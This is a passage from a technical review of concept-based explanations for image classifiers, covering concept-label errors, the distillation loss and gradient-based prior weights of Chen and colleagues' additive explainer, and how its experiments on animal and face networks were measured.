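| True labels, several objects of which at least one has the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% random label errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
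| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifier was almost perfect in every row, including those where the concepts were badly wrong.

One cause of such errors is covariate shift, where a concept keeps its meaning but looks different in the images used to learn it. A detector for "striped" that learned from abstract patterns may fail on a small striped square. It got 98 percent right on patterns like those it had learned from, so a test on its own kind of data would have revealed nothing. To estimate the danger, Schmalwasser and colleagues use an upper bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

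error on the task ≤ error on the training images + d/2 + Ω + λ

The divergence d expresses how different the two sets of images are, Ω allows for limited data, and λ is the combined error of the best single detector for both sets. They assume that λ is negligible, which holds only if the concept means the same in both. To estimate d, they train a classifier to tell the two sets apart from the network's activations and insert its error rate ε:

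d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

If the classifier can only guess, ε is 0.5 and d is 0. At an error rate of 5 percent, d is 1.8, and the bound allows a concept error of at least 0.9, which rules out almost nothing. The measure is more useful for ranking possible training sets. On Elements, its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9. For CUB-200 and Broden, a general collection of images with concept labels, it was above 0.85, though a correlation based on two datasets is weak evidence. The measure also doesn't require concept labels for the task's images.

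The other cause is systematic error in the labels. Many post-hoc models get their concept labels from vision-language models, which connect images with text. If such a model labels every photograph of water "boat", the projection will learn to detect water. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that, for a standard linear projection, training on substitute labels c̃ instead of the true labels c still finds the best solution if

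E[(c̃ − c)·a_j] = 0 for every activation a_j

This holds when the labels are correct, and also when their errors are unrelated to the activations. Random errors largely average out, and 98 percent of the concepts were still correct with a quarter of the labels wrong. Their two measures for substitute labels are therefore the average size of the label errors and the correlation of these errors with the activations. Both require some true labels. On the first 50 concepts of CUB-200 as well, the errors of all three vision-language models correlated significantly with the activations, while random errors did not.

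The measures don't always agree. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation on Elements, at 0.142 against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, and Schmalwasser and colleagues prefer it on that criterion. It also got the most concepts right of the three. Yet with the correct rule, its scores gave 4 percent accuracy, barely above the 2.8 percent expected from guessing. A likely reason is that each image has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so a detector that almost always outputs "absent" is right about most concepts but useless for classifying the image. Schmalwasser and colleagues observed that Grounding DINO had trouble detecting these concepts at all. A third measure, the cosine similarity between learned and true concept directions, is no more reliable. It was 0.02 for the projection with random label errors, even though that projection got 98 percent of the concepts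 right.

### What applies to an additive explainer

The reconstruction argument concerns bottleneck models, which must get all their information about the class from the concept scores. An additive explainer does not have to recover anything from the scores, because it receives the feature maps directly and can encode the necessary information in the weights. The warning about accuracy therefore applies even more strongly to the explainer, which could achieve a small residual with random concept scores, and with far fewer of them than a bottleneck model would need.

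Whether the two causes of error apply depends on where the detectors come from. Chen and colleagues allow ready-made detectors, which carry a risk of covariate shift. Users can estimate the shift by training a classifier to separate the two sets of images. In the face experiment, the detectors and the performer learned from the same collection, so shift is a minor concern as long as the faces to be explained resemble that collection. Systematic label errors remain possible, since a label such as "young" depends on someone's judgement. The animal filters learned without concept labels, so neither cause applies in its original form, and the main risk is that a person later gives a filter the wrong name.

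Random label errors may also do more harm in an additive explanation than in a classification. If a random 25 percent of a detector's training labels were wrong, the probability it outputs is at best 0.75 for a concept that is certainly present and 0.25 for one that is certainly absent. A threshold of 0.5 still classifies both correctly, but in an additive explanation the absent concept contributes a quarter of its weight.

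The test with the correct rule is possible in Elements because the concepts define the classes. It can't be applied to explanations of a trained performer because nobody knows the correct weights for them.

### Checking a concept score by changing the image

A detector can be accurate and still depend on the wrong part of the image. Zhang and colleagues recall a CNN that used eye features to decide whether a person was wearing lipstick. If its "lipstick" score served as a concept, the explanation would attribute to lipstick what the network had found around the eyes.

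*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, July 2026) proposes an audit that could reveal such cases. The audit alters regions of an image, records how each concept score changes, and gives more weight to versions that stay close to the original. It then fits XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, to predict the change in the score from the regions altered. This indicates which regions the score depends on, and one can compare them with where the concept should be. The audit also checks whether the result is stable and consistent.

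Mollapour and colleagues applied the audit to photographs of the retina, with concepts such as lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. Scores based on MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, depended more closely on the right regions than scores from a vision-language model. The vision-language model's scores did better on faithfulness for vessels and on stability under some image artefacts. For MedSAM, the audit's fitted trees reproduced about 85 percent of the variation in the concept scores (R² = 0.8503). That figure measures how well the trees fit the scores, and a score that depends on the wrong region could be just as predictable.

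In the bird experiment, such an audit would mean covering the wing and checking that the "wing" score falls while the "head" score stays about the same. Covering the eyes would expose the problem with the lipstick detector. A concept such as "young" is harder to audit because it has no specific region to cover. The audit would test only the concept scores, so the explainer's weights could still be wrong.

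## How the explainer is trained, and why matching scores is not enough

Before training, the weights that the explainer outputs mean nothing. To improve them, Chen and colleagues run the performer's training images through both networks and compare the explainer's sum with the performer's score. The distillation loss measures the mismatch on one image:

L = (ŷ − Σ_i α_i·y_i − b)²

This loss is the square of the residual. For the invented photograph with a score of 10 and a sum of 9.4, it is 0.36. Gradient descent then changes the explainer's parameters and the constant b in small steps that reduce the loss over the training images. The explainer is a large network, a 152-layer ResNet. It belongs to the family of networks with skip connections, which Chen and colleagues excluded when they chose performers.

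The loss uses no human labels. If the performer gives a photograph of a cat a "bird" score of 8, the explainer has to reproduce the 8, because its purpose is to explain the performer's mistake. A label would pull the explainer's sum towards the right answer and away from the performer's score. Chen and colleagues also worry that annotations would introduce people's subjective views and lead to explanations that only look good. Without labels, however, the explainer has to learn up to 512 weights per image from a single number, the performer's score.

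### One equation for many weights

A single total does not determine image-specific weights. Suppose the concept scores are 2 and 4, and ŷ − b is 8. The loss is zero for weights of 4 and 0 (contributions of 8 and 0), 0 and 2 (contributions of 0 and 8), or 2 and 1 (contributions of 4 and 4). Even the signs of the weights are not determined, since weights of 6 and −1 also give zero loss, with contributions of 12 and −4.

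The same freedom exists with any number of concepts. If no concept score is zero, one can choose any shares s_i(I) that add up to 1 and set

α_i(I) = s_i(I)·(ŷ − b) / y_i(I)

Each contribution α_i·y_i is then s_i·(ŷ − b), and the contributions sum to exactly ŷ − b. A concept with a score of zero contributes nothing, whatever its weight, and the others can divide the total in any way. With 39 face attributes, 38 shares can be chosen freely for every face. Requiring positive weights narrows the choice but doesn't determine a unique set of shares. In the example, α_1 could still lie anywhere between 0 and 4.

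If the weights were the same for every image, more training images would determine them. Suppose that the performer computes 2·y_1 + y_2 + b, and that a second photograph has concept scores of 3 and 1, so that ŷ − b is 7. Only the fixed weights 2 and 1 satisfy the equations for both photographs. But an explainer with image-specific weights can output 4 and 0 for the first photograph and 7/3 and 0 for the second. It can give the second concept a weight of zero in every photograph where the first concept has a non-zero score, although the performer uses both concepts.

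A real explainer is less free than this because it has to work on new images too. But Chen and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that training will find the true weights, even though a constant pair such as 2 and 1 is easier to learn than a ratio that changes with each photograph. Their explainers trained with the distillation loss alone usually credited very few filters and ignored most of the strongly activated ones.

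### Biased interpretation

Chen and colleagues call this outcome biased interpretation. They compare it to overfitting and suspect that the explainer has too many parameters for the task. The explainer can reach the right total by crediting only a few concepts, without learning how the performer's score depends on all of them.

The name covers only one kind of error, since an explainer can also spread credit too evenly. If a performer relies only on the beak, the explainer should credit only the beak, and dividing the credit evenly among ten parts would be a mistake. Uneven credit can therefore suggest that an explanation is wrong, but it doesn't prove it.

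Other additive models can have the same problem. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) start from the same kind of sum, with weights that a network computes from the input. They remark that such a model, without further constraints, is nearly as powerful as any deep neural network and no more interpretable. The same applies to the explainer when it is trained on scores alone.

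Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, found the same weakness in a recent design for tabular data. A mesomorphic network outputs a set of linear weights, including the intercept, for each row of a table. It makes its own predictions rather than explaining another network's, but the equation has the same form. The original design also penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, a common way to obtain short explanations. Hammer and colleagues argue that this penalty encourages the network to concentrate the whole prediction in one weight.

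In the paper's example, the true weights are 1 and 3 and the features are 2 and 4, so the output is 14. Weights of 7 and 0 also produce 14, but the penalty would not favour them over the true weights, because they add up to 7 and the true ones add up to 4. It would favour 0 and 3.5, because the larger feature needs a smaller weight to produce the same output. The general argument is still correct, and the arithmetic shows that the penalty gives the credit to whichever feature has the largest absolute value.

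Hammer and colleagues showed this effect on data generated from 1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1·x_2 plus noise, for which the true slopes are known. At a test point where x_1 was −0.095 and x_2 was −0.333, the true slopes are 0.667 and 0.905, but the network gave −0.005 and 0.009. It put nearly everything into the intercept, whose input is a constant 1 and therefore larger in magnitude than either feature. A reader would have concluded that neither feature mattered. Yet the network's mean squared error on test data was 0.0115, close to the 0.01 that the noise makes unavoidable.

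The same difficulty affects explanations that aren't sums. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the algorithm a network runs and where in the network it runs. The paper calls an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes a fixed set of tests. For a trained network with a simple layered design, two different candidate algorithms both passed strict causal tests, each in several places. An explanation that divides up a score faces a much weaker test, because it only has to get the total right.

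### Adding prior weights

To narrow the choice, Chen and colleagues compute a rough weight w_i for every concept and image from the performer's gradients. They call these prior weights and add a second term to the loss that penalises the explainer for departing from them:

Loss = L + λ(t)·ℒ(α, w), with λ(t) = β/√t

Here t is the epoch number (an epoch is one pass through the training images), and β is a constant. The form of the prior loss ℒ depends on whether the weights may be negative.

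For body parts, Chen and colleagues require positive weights. The last layer of the explainer therefore applies the softplus function to each raw output x:

α = log(1 + exp(x))

A raw output of 3 becomes 3.05, 0 becomes 0.69, and −3 becomes 0.05, so a weight can come close to zero but never reach it. The prior loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets of weights after each has been scaled to add up to 1. With ᾱ_i and w̄_i for the scaled weights, the usual form is

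ℒ = −Σ_i w̄_i·log ᾱ_i

which is smallest when ᾱ equals w̄. Chen and colleagues write only "crossEntropy" and list α before w. If α took the place of the target, the loss would be smallest with all the weight on the concept that has the largest prior, which is the very outcome they want to prevent. The form above is presumably the one they mean.

Because the weights are positive and the filters' concept scores are never negative, the explainer's sum can never fall below the constant b. Training therefore has to make b low to reproduce the low scores of photographs without the animal. The body parts' contributions then have to add up to the whole difference between b and the score. If b were −8 and a photograph scored 10, they would total 18.

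For faces, where weights can have either sign, the prior loss is a squared distance between the two sets of weights, each scaled to length 1:

ℒ = ‖α/‖α‖ − w/‖w‖‖² = 2 − 2·cos φ

where φ is the angle between α and w. The loss is 0 if they point in the same direction and 4 if they point in opposite ones.

Both forms compare only proportions. Doubling every weight changes neither loss, so the prior fixes the ratios between the weights and the distillation loss fixes their overall size. The two demands rarely conflict. If w is the prior for an image, the weights

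α_i = w_i·(ŷ − b) / Σ_j w_j·y_j

satisfy both perfectly, provided that Σ_j w_j·y_j has the same sign as ŷ − b. In the example with concept scores of 2 and 4, a prior of 20 and 10 would lead to weights of 2 and 1, and a prior of 1 and 0 would lead to 4 and 0. The residual is zero in both cases. How good the explanation is therefore depends heavily on how good the prior is.

### Prior weights for filters

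In the animal experiment, the concept score y_i is the sum of filter i's activations x_hwi over all positions (h, w) of its map. A small change in the maps changes the performer's score by roughly

Δŷ ≈ Σ_i Σ_(h,w) (∂ŷ/∂x_hwi)·Δx_hwi

If the gradient were the same everywhere on a map, one could take it out of the inner sum, and what remained would be that gradient times Δy_i. In reality the gradient varies, and Chen and colleagues replace it with an average:

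w_i = (1/Z)·Σ_(h,w) ∂ŷ/∂x_hwi

If Z is the number of positions, this is the mean gradient. Calculating Z is unnecessary because the prior loss rescales the weights.

Averaging can distort the result. For example, if a map has four positions with gradients of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the filter's whole activation of 5 is at the first, the filter's contribution is 3 points using the gradient at that position but 1.5 using the mean gradient of 0.3. The mask described earlier confines each filter's response to one compact spot, so most of the averaged gradients come from positions where the filter did not respond.

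Chen and colleagues also set negative prior weights to zero, reasoning that a filter for a part of a bird should count towards "bird". A filter whose response lowers the performer's score then has a prior of zero, and softplus still gives it a slightly positive weight, so the explanation cannot show evidence against the class. If a "wing" filter sometimes responds to something that lowers the performer's "bird" score, the pie chart will show at most a thin slice for it.

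### Prior weights for face attributes

The face attributes need a different calculation, because "attractive" is not computed from "young" or "goatee". All these outputs depend on a common set of features x, for which Chen and colleagues take the 4,096 outputs of the performer's first fully connected layer. They ask how much the target score changes when one moves x in the direction that raises concept i fastest. That direction is the concept's gradient, so let

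Δx = ε·∂y_i/∂x

with a small ε. To first order, the concept score and the target score then change by

Δy_i ≈ ε·‖∂y_i/∂x‖² and Δŷ ≈ ε·⟨∂ŷ/∂x, ∂y_i/∂x⟩

where the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. The prior weight is the ratio of the two changes:

w_i = ⟨∂ŷ/∂x, ∂y_i/∂x⟩ / ‖∂y_i/∂x‖²

If raising "young" by 1 in this way raises "attractive" by 0.4, the prior weight of "young" is 0.4.

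A small case with a known answer reveals a flaw. Let there be two features and

y_1 = x_1, y_2 = x_1 + x_2, ŷ = 3x_1 + x_2

The exact decomposition is ŷ = 2·y_1 + y_2, so the weights should be 2 and 1. The gradients are (1, 0) for the first concept, (1, 1) for the second and (3, 1) for the target. The formula gives

w_1 = 3/1 = 3 and w_2 = (3 + 1)/2 = 2

Both weights are too large because x_1 belongs to both concepts and each concept receives full credit for it. With x_1 = x_2 = 2, the concept scores are 2 and 4 and the target score is 8, as in the earlier example. The prior weights would give 3·2 + 2·4 = 14. Scaling them down to fit the target score gives weights of 1.71 and 1.14 and contributions of 3.43 and 4.57, but the correct contributions are 4 and 4. The residual is zero, so it does not reveal this error.

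The error can be worse than this. If the target were x_1, the exact decomposition would give the second concept a weight of 0, but the formula would still give it 0.5. Face attributes overlap a great deal. For example, "heavy makeup" and "wearing lipstick" must depend on many of the same features, and the formula would count those shared features toward both.

One could avoid the double counting by choosing all weights together, so that Σ_i α_i·∂y_i/∂x comes as close as possible to ∂ŷ/∂x. In the example, this means solving

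α_1·(1, 0) + α_2·(1, 1) = (3, 1)

and the only solution is 2 and 1. For 39 attributes it takes a system of 39 linear equations per face, which is a trivial amount of work for a computer. The solution becomes unstable if two concepts have almost the same gradient, since the data then hardly distinguish between them.

The filters don't have this problem. Each filter's score is a sum over only its own map, so the gradients of different concepts do not overlap. Choosing all the weights together would give the mean gradient of each filter, the prior that Chen and colleagues already use.

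### Do gradients explain single images?

Chen and colleagues knew that gradients are a doubtful guide. They say the prior rests on strong assumptions and is meant only to prevent the worst cases of biased interpretation. In the 2018 preprint, they go further and criticise an earlier method for assuming that a feature's importance is proportional to its gradient, an assumption they call "quite problematic".

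The method in question is that of Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*. It uses the same kind of CNN, with filters for body parts. The layers after the last feature maps consist of linear steps and ReLUs, so for any one image they act as a linear function of the activations:

ŷ = Σ_(h,w,i) g_hwi·x_hwi + b, with g = ∂ŷ/∂x

The constant b differs from image to image and accounts for whatever the products do not. Zhang and colleagues then average the gradient over each map, so a filter's contribution is its mean gradient times its summed activation. This equals w_i·y_i, the prior weight times the concept score in the 2019 method.

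The method builds a tree from these lists. Every training image that shows the animal starts as a leaf with its own gradients. The algorithm merges images into groups step by step, gives each group a common set of weights and drops the filters that matter little to that group. It favors mergers that keep the animal distinguishable from other images while leaving few groups. For the VGG-16 networks trained on the Pascal animals, the trees averaged 3.8 groups just below the root and about 360 at the hundredth level. A group near the root might represent standing birds, with a typical division of credit among their parts.

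Zhang and colleagues treat the gradient products of a single image as the true contributions of its filters and judge the groups against them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the groups just below the root reached 0.22 for these networks and those at the hundredth level reached 0.67. The leaves reached 1.00 only because each leaf consists of the same gradient products used as the standard. In a more independent test, the researchers deleted a part's filters and recorded how much the score fell. For birds, the average error near the root was 1.3 percent of the average score, and at the hundredth level it was 0.9 percent. These results are encouraging for gradients, but the published formula averages signed differences, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel.

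The two papers have the same corresponding author, Quanshi Zhang, but each criticizes the other's approach. The tree paper claims that gradients reflect a CNN's predictions "more directly and strictly" than distillation does. The preprint says gradients are acceptable for a tree, because a tree describes a whole group of images and errors on single images matter little, but that they aren't good enough to explain one image. Yet the preprint's explainer learns its ratios from the same gradients, image by image.

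Chen and colleagues answer that the prior matters mainly in early epochs, after which the distillation loss dominates. How far this holds depends on β. With β = 10, the value used for the animals, λ is 10 in the first epoch, 5 in the fourth, 2 in the twenty-fifth and 1 in the hundredth. It would not fall to 0.1 until epoch 10,000.

For faces, β is 0.2 in the preprint and 3000 in the published paper. With the published value, λ is still 300 at epoch 100. An angle of 45 degrees between the explainer's weights and the prior then adds as much to the loss as a residual of about 13 points, which would be a large error for most classifiers. With β = 0.2, the same angle adds only as much as a residual of 0.1. The published setting is a lasting constraint, so "early guidance" describes it poorly. To test how many attributes an explainer needs, Chen and colleagues set β to 0.1 divided by the number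 of concepts, so those explainers learned almost without a prior.

Even if λ fell quickly to zero, it is not clear that the result would improve on the prior. The distillation loss changes a weight in proportion to

−∂L/∂α_i = 2·(ŷ − Σ_j α_j·y_j − b)·y_i

This is zero once the sum matches the score. If the explainer's weights are 1.71 and 1.14 by then, the loss does not move them towards 2 and 1. If the sum and the score still differ, the loss makes the largest changes to the weights of the concepts with the highest scores, whether or not the performer relies on them. Fitting many images may still favour simpler and perhaps truer weights, because all images share the explainer's parameters, but the loss does not require such weights.

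The prior narrows down which of the many exact solutions the explainer finds, and the measurements in the next section suggest that it helps. But it is unclear what the trained explainer adds to the prior. One could compute the prior weights for an image, scale them to match the score and use them as the explanation, without a second network. Chen and colleagues compare their explainer only with one trained on the distillation loss alone, so their experiments don't separate the benefit of the explainer from that of the gradients.

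*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) raises another doubt, which applies to networks with a softmax over several classes. Adding the same function of the image to all the scores leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, but can change the gradient of every score arbitrarily. For example, a network could add 5 points to both the "bird" and "cat" scores whenever the image contains a branch. The prior would then contain a strong effect of the branch, even though the branch doesn't help separate the two classes. This isn't strictly an error in an explanation of the "bird" score, because that score does rise by 5.

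### Constraining the weights throughout training

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola restrict the weights differently. They want the weights to change slowly enough that their self-explaining neural network behaves like a linear model near each input. The network computes concept scores h_i(x) and their weights θ_i(x) from the input x, then adds up the products to get its prediction f(x). It is itself a classifier trained on labels, so there is no separate performer to be faithful to.

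The product rule shows what this requires. The gradient of the sum has two parts:

∇f = Σ_i θ_i·∇h_i + Σ_i h_i·∇θ_i

The first part comes from changes in the concept scores and the second from changes in the weights. In a linear model the second part is zero. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add the penalty

‖∇f(x) − Σ_i θ_i(x)·∇h_i(x)‖

to the training loss, which is the size of the second part. A reader can then take a weight of 2 to mean that the prediction rises by about 2 when the concept score rises by 1 and the other concept scores stay the same. The weights in a biased interpretation need not have that meaning.

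The penalty applies to all concepts jointly, so it avoids the double counting in the prior for face attributes. In the example with ŷ = 3x_1 + x_2 and concept scores of 2 and 4, the following weights all reproduce the score of 8:

| How one chooses the weights | Weights | Contributions | Distance from the performer's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All credit to the first concept | 4 and 0 | 8 and 0 | 1.41 |
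| Smallest sum of absolute weights | 0 and 2 | 0 and 8 | 1.41 |
| Gradient descent on two free weights, starting from zero | 0.8 and 1.6 | 1.6 and 6.4 | 0.85 |
| Prior for shared features, scaled to fit | 1.71 and 1.14 | 3.43 and 4.57 | 0.20 |
| Weights that match the gradient jointly | 2 and 1 | 4 and 4 | 0 |

The prior comes much closer to the correct weights than the methods that ignore gradients, but only the joint condition finds them.

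One could use a similar penalty for an explainer, with the performer's gradient in place of ∇f, but it would have the same weaknesses as gradients. It can also conflict with matching the score when concepts interact. Suppose the performer computes x_1·x_2 and the concepts are x_1 and x_2. The gradient is (x_2, x_1), and with these weights the sum is 2·x_1·x_2, twice the score. If b is a constant, no weights can match both the gradient and the total. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set the balance between the prediction loss and the penalty by hand. The prior losses of Chen and colleagues avoid the conflict because they compare only proportions, so the weights can be halved and still match the prior.

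Hammer and colleagues point out two practical problems with the gradient penalty. A deep network's gradient can fluctuate over tiny distances and may not reflect the larger trend, and training with the penalty requires second derivatives, which take a lot of memory and time to compute. They instead test the weights at some distance from the input. They create artificial neighbours on the line between a data point and a similar one, predict the output at each neighbour using the original point's weights, and penalise the squared difference between that prediction and the full network's output there.

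On the data from 1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1·x_2, this changed the two slopes from about zero to 0.656 and 0.913, close to the true values of 0.667 and 0.905. The mean squared error rose only from 0.0115 to 0.0118. On a harder synthetic dataset with sudden jumps, the error of the local slopes fell from 3.95 to 0.13, though the penalty trains for something close to that measure. The method had no consistent advantage over older ones on tests of whether the weights rank the features correctly. Hammer and colleagues have applied it only to tabular data, and they leave images and the fair division of interactions to future work.

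*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists six kinds of constraint on weights that depend on the input. Besides gradient penalties, these include requiring the weights to be positive and add up to 1, limiting the number of features with a non-zero weight, and using architectures that determine the weights by design. The survey notes that later networks modelled on the self-explaining one depart from its gradient constraint. It also cites studies in which attention weights, which add up to 1, did not match the features' actual importance. A constraint can make the weights unique without making them correct, so only a separate test can establish whether it leads to the real reasons for the performer's predictions.

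## What the experiments measured and found

Chen and colleagues tested their explainers in two experiments, one on animals and one on faces. In both, they compared an explainer trained with prior weights to a distillation-only explainer, which learned only from the performer's score.

The animal photographs come from Pascal-Part, which includes outlines of body parts. The experiments cover six animals (bird, cat, cow, dog, horse and sheep) and four network designs (AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16), which makes 24 performers, each with its own explainer. The performers' average accuracies match those that Zhang and colleagues published for their part-based CNNs, so they are probably the same networks. The face performer is the VGG-16 trained on CelebA.

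Both experiments use the 152-layer ResNet as the explainer. Chen and colleagues removed two of its pooling layers because the feature maps it takes as input are already small.

The experiments measured whether the explainer gives each concept the right amount of credit and, separately, how much of the performer's score it fails to reproduce. Reproducing most of the score doesn't show that the credit is right.

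### Removing parts of a dog

The most direct test of the contributions covers only one animal, the dog. The standard for part p is y*_p, the rescaled change in the performer's score after Chen and colleagues set all filters for that part to zero. The error of the explainer's contribution C_p is

error_p = mean of |C_p − y*_p| / mean of |ŷ|

with both means taken over the photographs. If the scores average 10 points, an error of 0.2 means that the contribution is 2 points off on average.

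| Part | Distillation only | With prior, β = 10 | With prior, β = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.399 | 0.202 | 0.181 |
| Mouth and nose | 0.267 | 0.140 | 0.153 |
| Ear | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| Torso | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.019 |
| Leg | 0.084 | 0.092 | 0.053 |
| Mean | 0.164 | 0.100 | 0.089 |

The prior lowers the mean error by 39 percent at β = 10 and by 46 percent at β = 25. Nearly all of the gain comes from the eyes and from the mouth and nose. At β = 10, the error for the torso and the legs is slightly higher than with distillation alone.

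This is the best evidence in the paper that the prior improves the explanations, but the remaining errors are larger than they appear from the mean. Readers see all five parts of an explanation at once, and the five errors add up to 44 percent of the average score at β = 25, compared with 82 percent for the distillation-only explainer. Some of this error is due to the standard, which does not allow for the constant b.

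A low error can also mean that a part contributes little. If the torso's true contribution were 3 percent of the score, an error of 0.019 would be almost two thirds of that contribution. This is realistic because Zhang and colleagues observed that part-based CNNs usually encode heads in their last convolutional layer. Chen and colleagues do not list the parts' true contributions or say which of the four dog performers they tested.

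### What takes the place of a removed part

Removing a part means putting something else in its place, and the choice of replacement can affect which explanation looks best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Back to the Baseline* for methods that rank the pixels of an image by importance. A common test, called Deletion, replaces the most important pixels first and measures how quickly the class score falls. They applied it to more than 15 ranking methods on a ResNet-50, with replacements that included zeros, average values, random noise and shuffled pixels. The order of the methods changed considerably with the replacement.

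The same happens in a linear model. Picard and colleagues prove that if zeros replace the removed values, multiplying each input by its gradient gives an optimal ranking. If one adds random noise instead, the gradient alone is optimal. Take ŷ = 2·y_1 + 3·y_2 with y_1 = 5 and y_2 = 1. Setting y_1 to zero lowers the score by 10 points, and setting y_2 to zero lowers it by 3, so y_1 matters more. Noise between 0 and 1 adds 0.5 on average, which raises the score by 1 point for y_1 and 1.5 for y_2, so y_2 matters more under this test.

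The dog test replaces what it removes with zeros, and a filter's prior weight times its concept score is a form of gradient times input. If the performer's last layers are close to linear, this product approximates the effect of setting the filter to zero, so the test suits the prior particularly well. The distillation-only explainer had no access to gradients. The lower errors are a real improvement when removal means setting values to zero, but a different replacement might have produced a smaller gain or none.

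Zero is at least a natural choice for these filters, because it is the value a filter has when it doesn't respond, whereas black squares in photographs may be absent from the training data. But a feature map in which every eye filter is zero while the mouth, nose and ear filters respond as usual may still be unlike anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues call such inputs out-of-distribution. None of the existing replacements they tested both removed the information and kept the image similar to the training data. For most replacements, the network confidently predicted some class even when the replacement filled the whole image.

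Retraining avoids part of this problem. *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (2020) uses a framework called RemOve And Retrain to compare rankings of concepts for bird photographs. This kind of test removes the highest-ranked concepts, retrains the model without them and measures how far its accuracy falls. Because the new model has been trained without those concepts, a drop is more likely to reflect missing information. However, the new model may use concepts that the original did not. The simpler removal test is therefore better suited to explaining one trained performer, despite its artificial inputs.

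### How many concepts share the credit

In the 2018 preprint, Chen and colleagues also measure how widely an explainer spreads its credit. They convert the contributions to shares of their total absolute size and compute the entropy of these shares:

s_i = |α_i·y_i| / Σ_j |α_j·y_j| and H = −Σ_i s_i·log s_i

The entropy is zero if one concept receives everything and highest if all receive the same. With natural logarithms, an equal split among k concepts has an entropy of ln k, so exp(H) can serve as an effective number of concepts. The preprint does not state the base of the logarithm. Assuming it is the natural one, the reported averages convert as follows:

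| Performer | Concepts available | Effective number, distillation only | Effective number, with prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 256 | 47 | 170 |
| VGG-M | 512 | 151 | 334 |
| VGG-S | 512 | 59 | 341 |
| VGG-16 | 512 | 81 | 377 |
| Faces, average of four attributes | 39 | 23 | 25 |

For animals, the prior clearly spreads the credit across more attributes. For faces it makes almost no difference, and the distillation-only explainers already used more than half of the attributes. By this measure, biased interpretation was mainly a problem in the animal experiment.

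Even there, 47 or 151 effective concepts is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the explainer picks "very few". Base-2 logarithms would fit that description better, since they would make AlexNet's numbers 14 and 35. The severity of the problem also depends on the animal. For VGG-M, distillation alone gave an effective number of about 108 for cows and 278 for cats, and the prior raised the cat number only to 320.

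A wide spread does not prove that an explanation is correct. An explainer that gave AlexNet's 256 filters identical contributions for every photograph would have an effective number of 256, the best possible, without having learned anything about the performer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is indirect and not tied to the true explanation. The measure confirms that the prior changed the explainers in the intended direction, but judging whether that direction was right requires the dog test.

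### A standard built from the prior weights

The published paper replaces this measure with another, the conditional entropy H(c*|c). Here c is the list of the explainer's contributions for an image and c* the list of true ones. Chen and colleagues treat each difference between the two as a random error with a normal distribution, a mean of zero and the same variance σ² for all concepts. The entropy of such an error is

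H = ½·ln(2πe·σ²)

so a lower value means smaller errors. Values below zero are possible because the errors are continuous quantities.

The prior lowers H(c*|c) from −1.35 to −2.39 on AlexNet, from −1.96 to −4.79 on VGG-16, and from an average of 1.65 to 0.48 on faces. As a reference, Chen and colleagues give the entropy of c* itself, which is 1.16 for faces. The distillation-only explainers are above that, so their errors are larger than the supposedly true contributions, and an all-zero explanation would have scored better.

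But nobody knows the true contribution of a single filter or attribute, and Chen and colleagues substitute

c*_i = y_i·w_i·‖α‖/‖w‖

where w_i is the prior weight. The factor ‖α‖/‖w‖ scales the prior weights to the same overall length as the explainer's own. The "truth" is therefore the prior, towards which one of the two explainers was trained and the other was not. Subtracting the explainer's contribution c_i = α_i·y_i makes the circularity explicit:

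c*_i − c_i = ‖α‖·y_i·(w_i/‖w‖ − α_i/‖α‖)

The face explainers' prior loss sums the squares of the bracketed terms. The new measure uses the same terms and differs only in giving more influence to concepts with high scores and images with large weights. An explainer that copied the prior's proportions exactly would have no error, whatever the performer did.

The two-concept example from the discussion of the face prior shows how this can give a wrong explanation a better result than the correct one. The concept scores were 2 and 4, the correct weights 2 and 1, and the prior weights 3 and 2. For an explainer with the correct weights, the formula gives "true" contributions of 3.72 and 4.96, so its correct contributions of 4 and 4 count as errors. An explainer with weights of 1.71 and 1.14, which are in the same proportion as the prior weights, gets a perfect result even though its contributions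 of 3.43 and 4.57 are wrong.

H(c*|c) is useful for checking how closely the finished explainer still follows the prior. If the entropies are per concept, the mean squared difference for "male" is about 9 percent of the mean square of c*, and for "attractive" it is 45 percent. The "attractive" explainer thus departs substantially from the prior even with β = 3000. This measure counts every departure as an error, so it cannot determine whether the explainer moves toward the performer's real reasons. Chen and colleagues ran no removal test on faces, so there is no independent evidence that the face contributions are right.

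### How much of the animal score is left over

For the second question, Chen and colleagues first compare classification accuracy. They use the explainer's sum to decide whether the animal is present and check these decisions against the labels.

| Performer design | Performer's accuracy | Explainer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| VGG-M | 94.2% | 93.6% |
| VGG-S | 95.5% | 95.4% |
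| VGG-16 | 95.4% | 95.6% |

These differences are smaller than the accuracy the performers had already lost by being trained to have readable filters. Zhang and colleagues report that an ordinary VGG-S reached 97.7 percent accuracy on the same animals and an ordinary VGG-M reached 96.8 percent.

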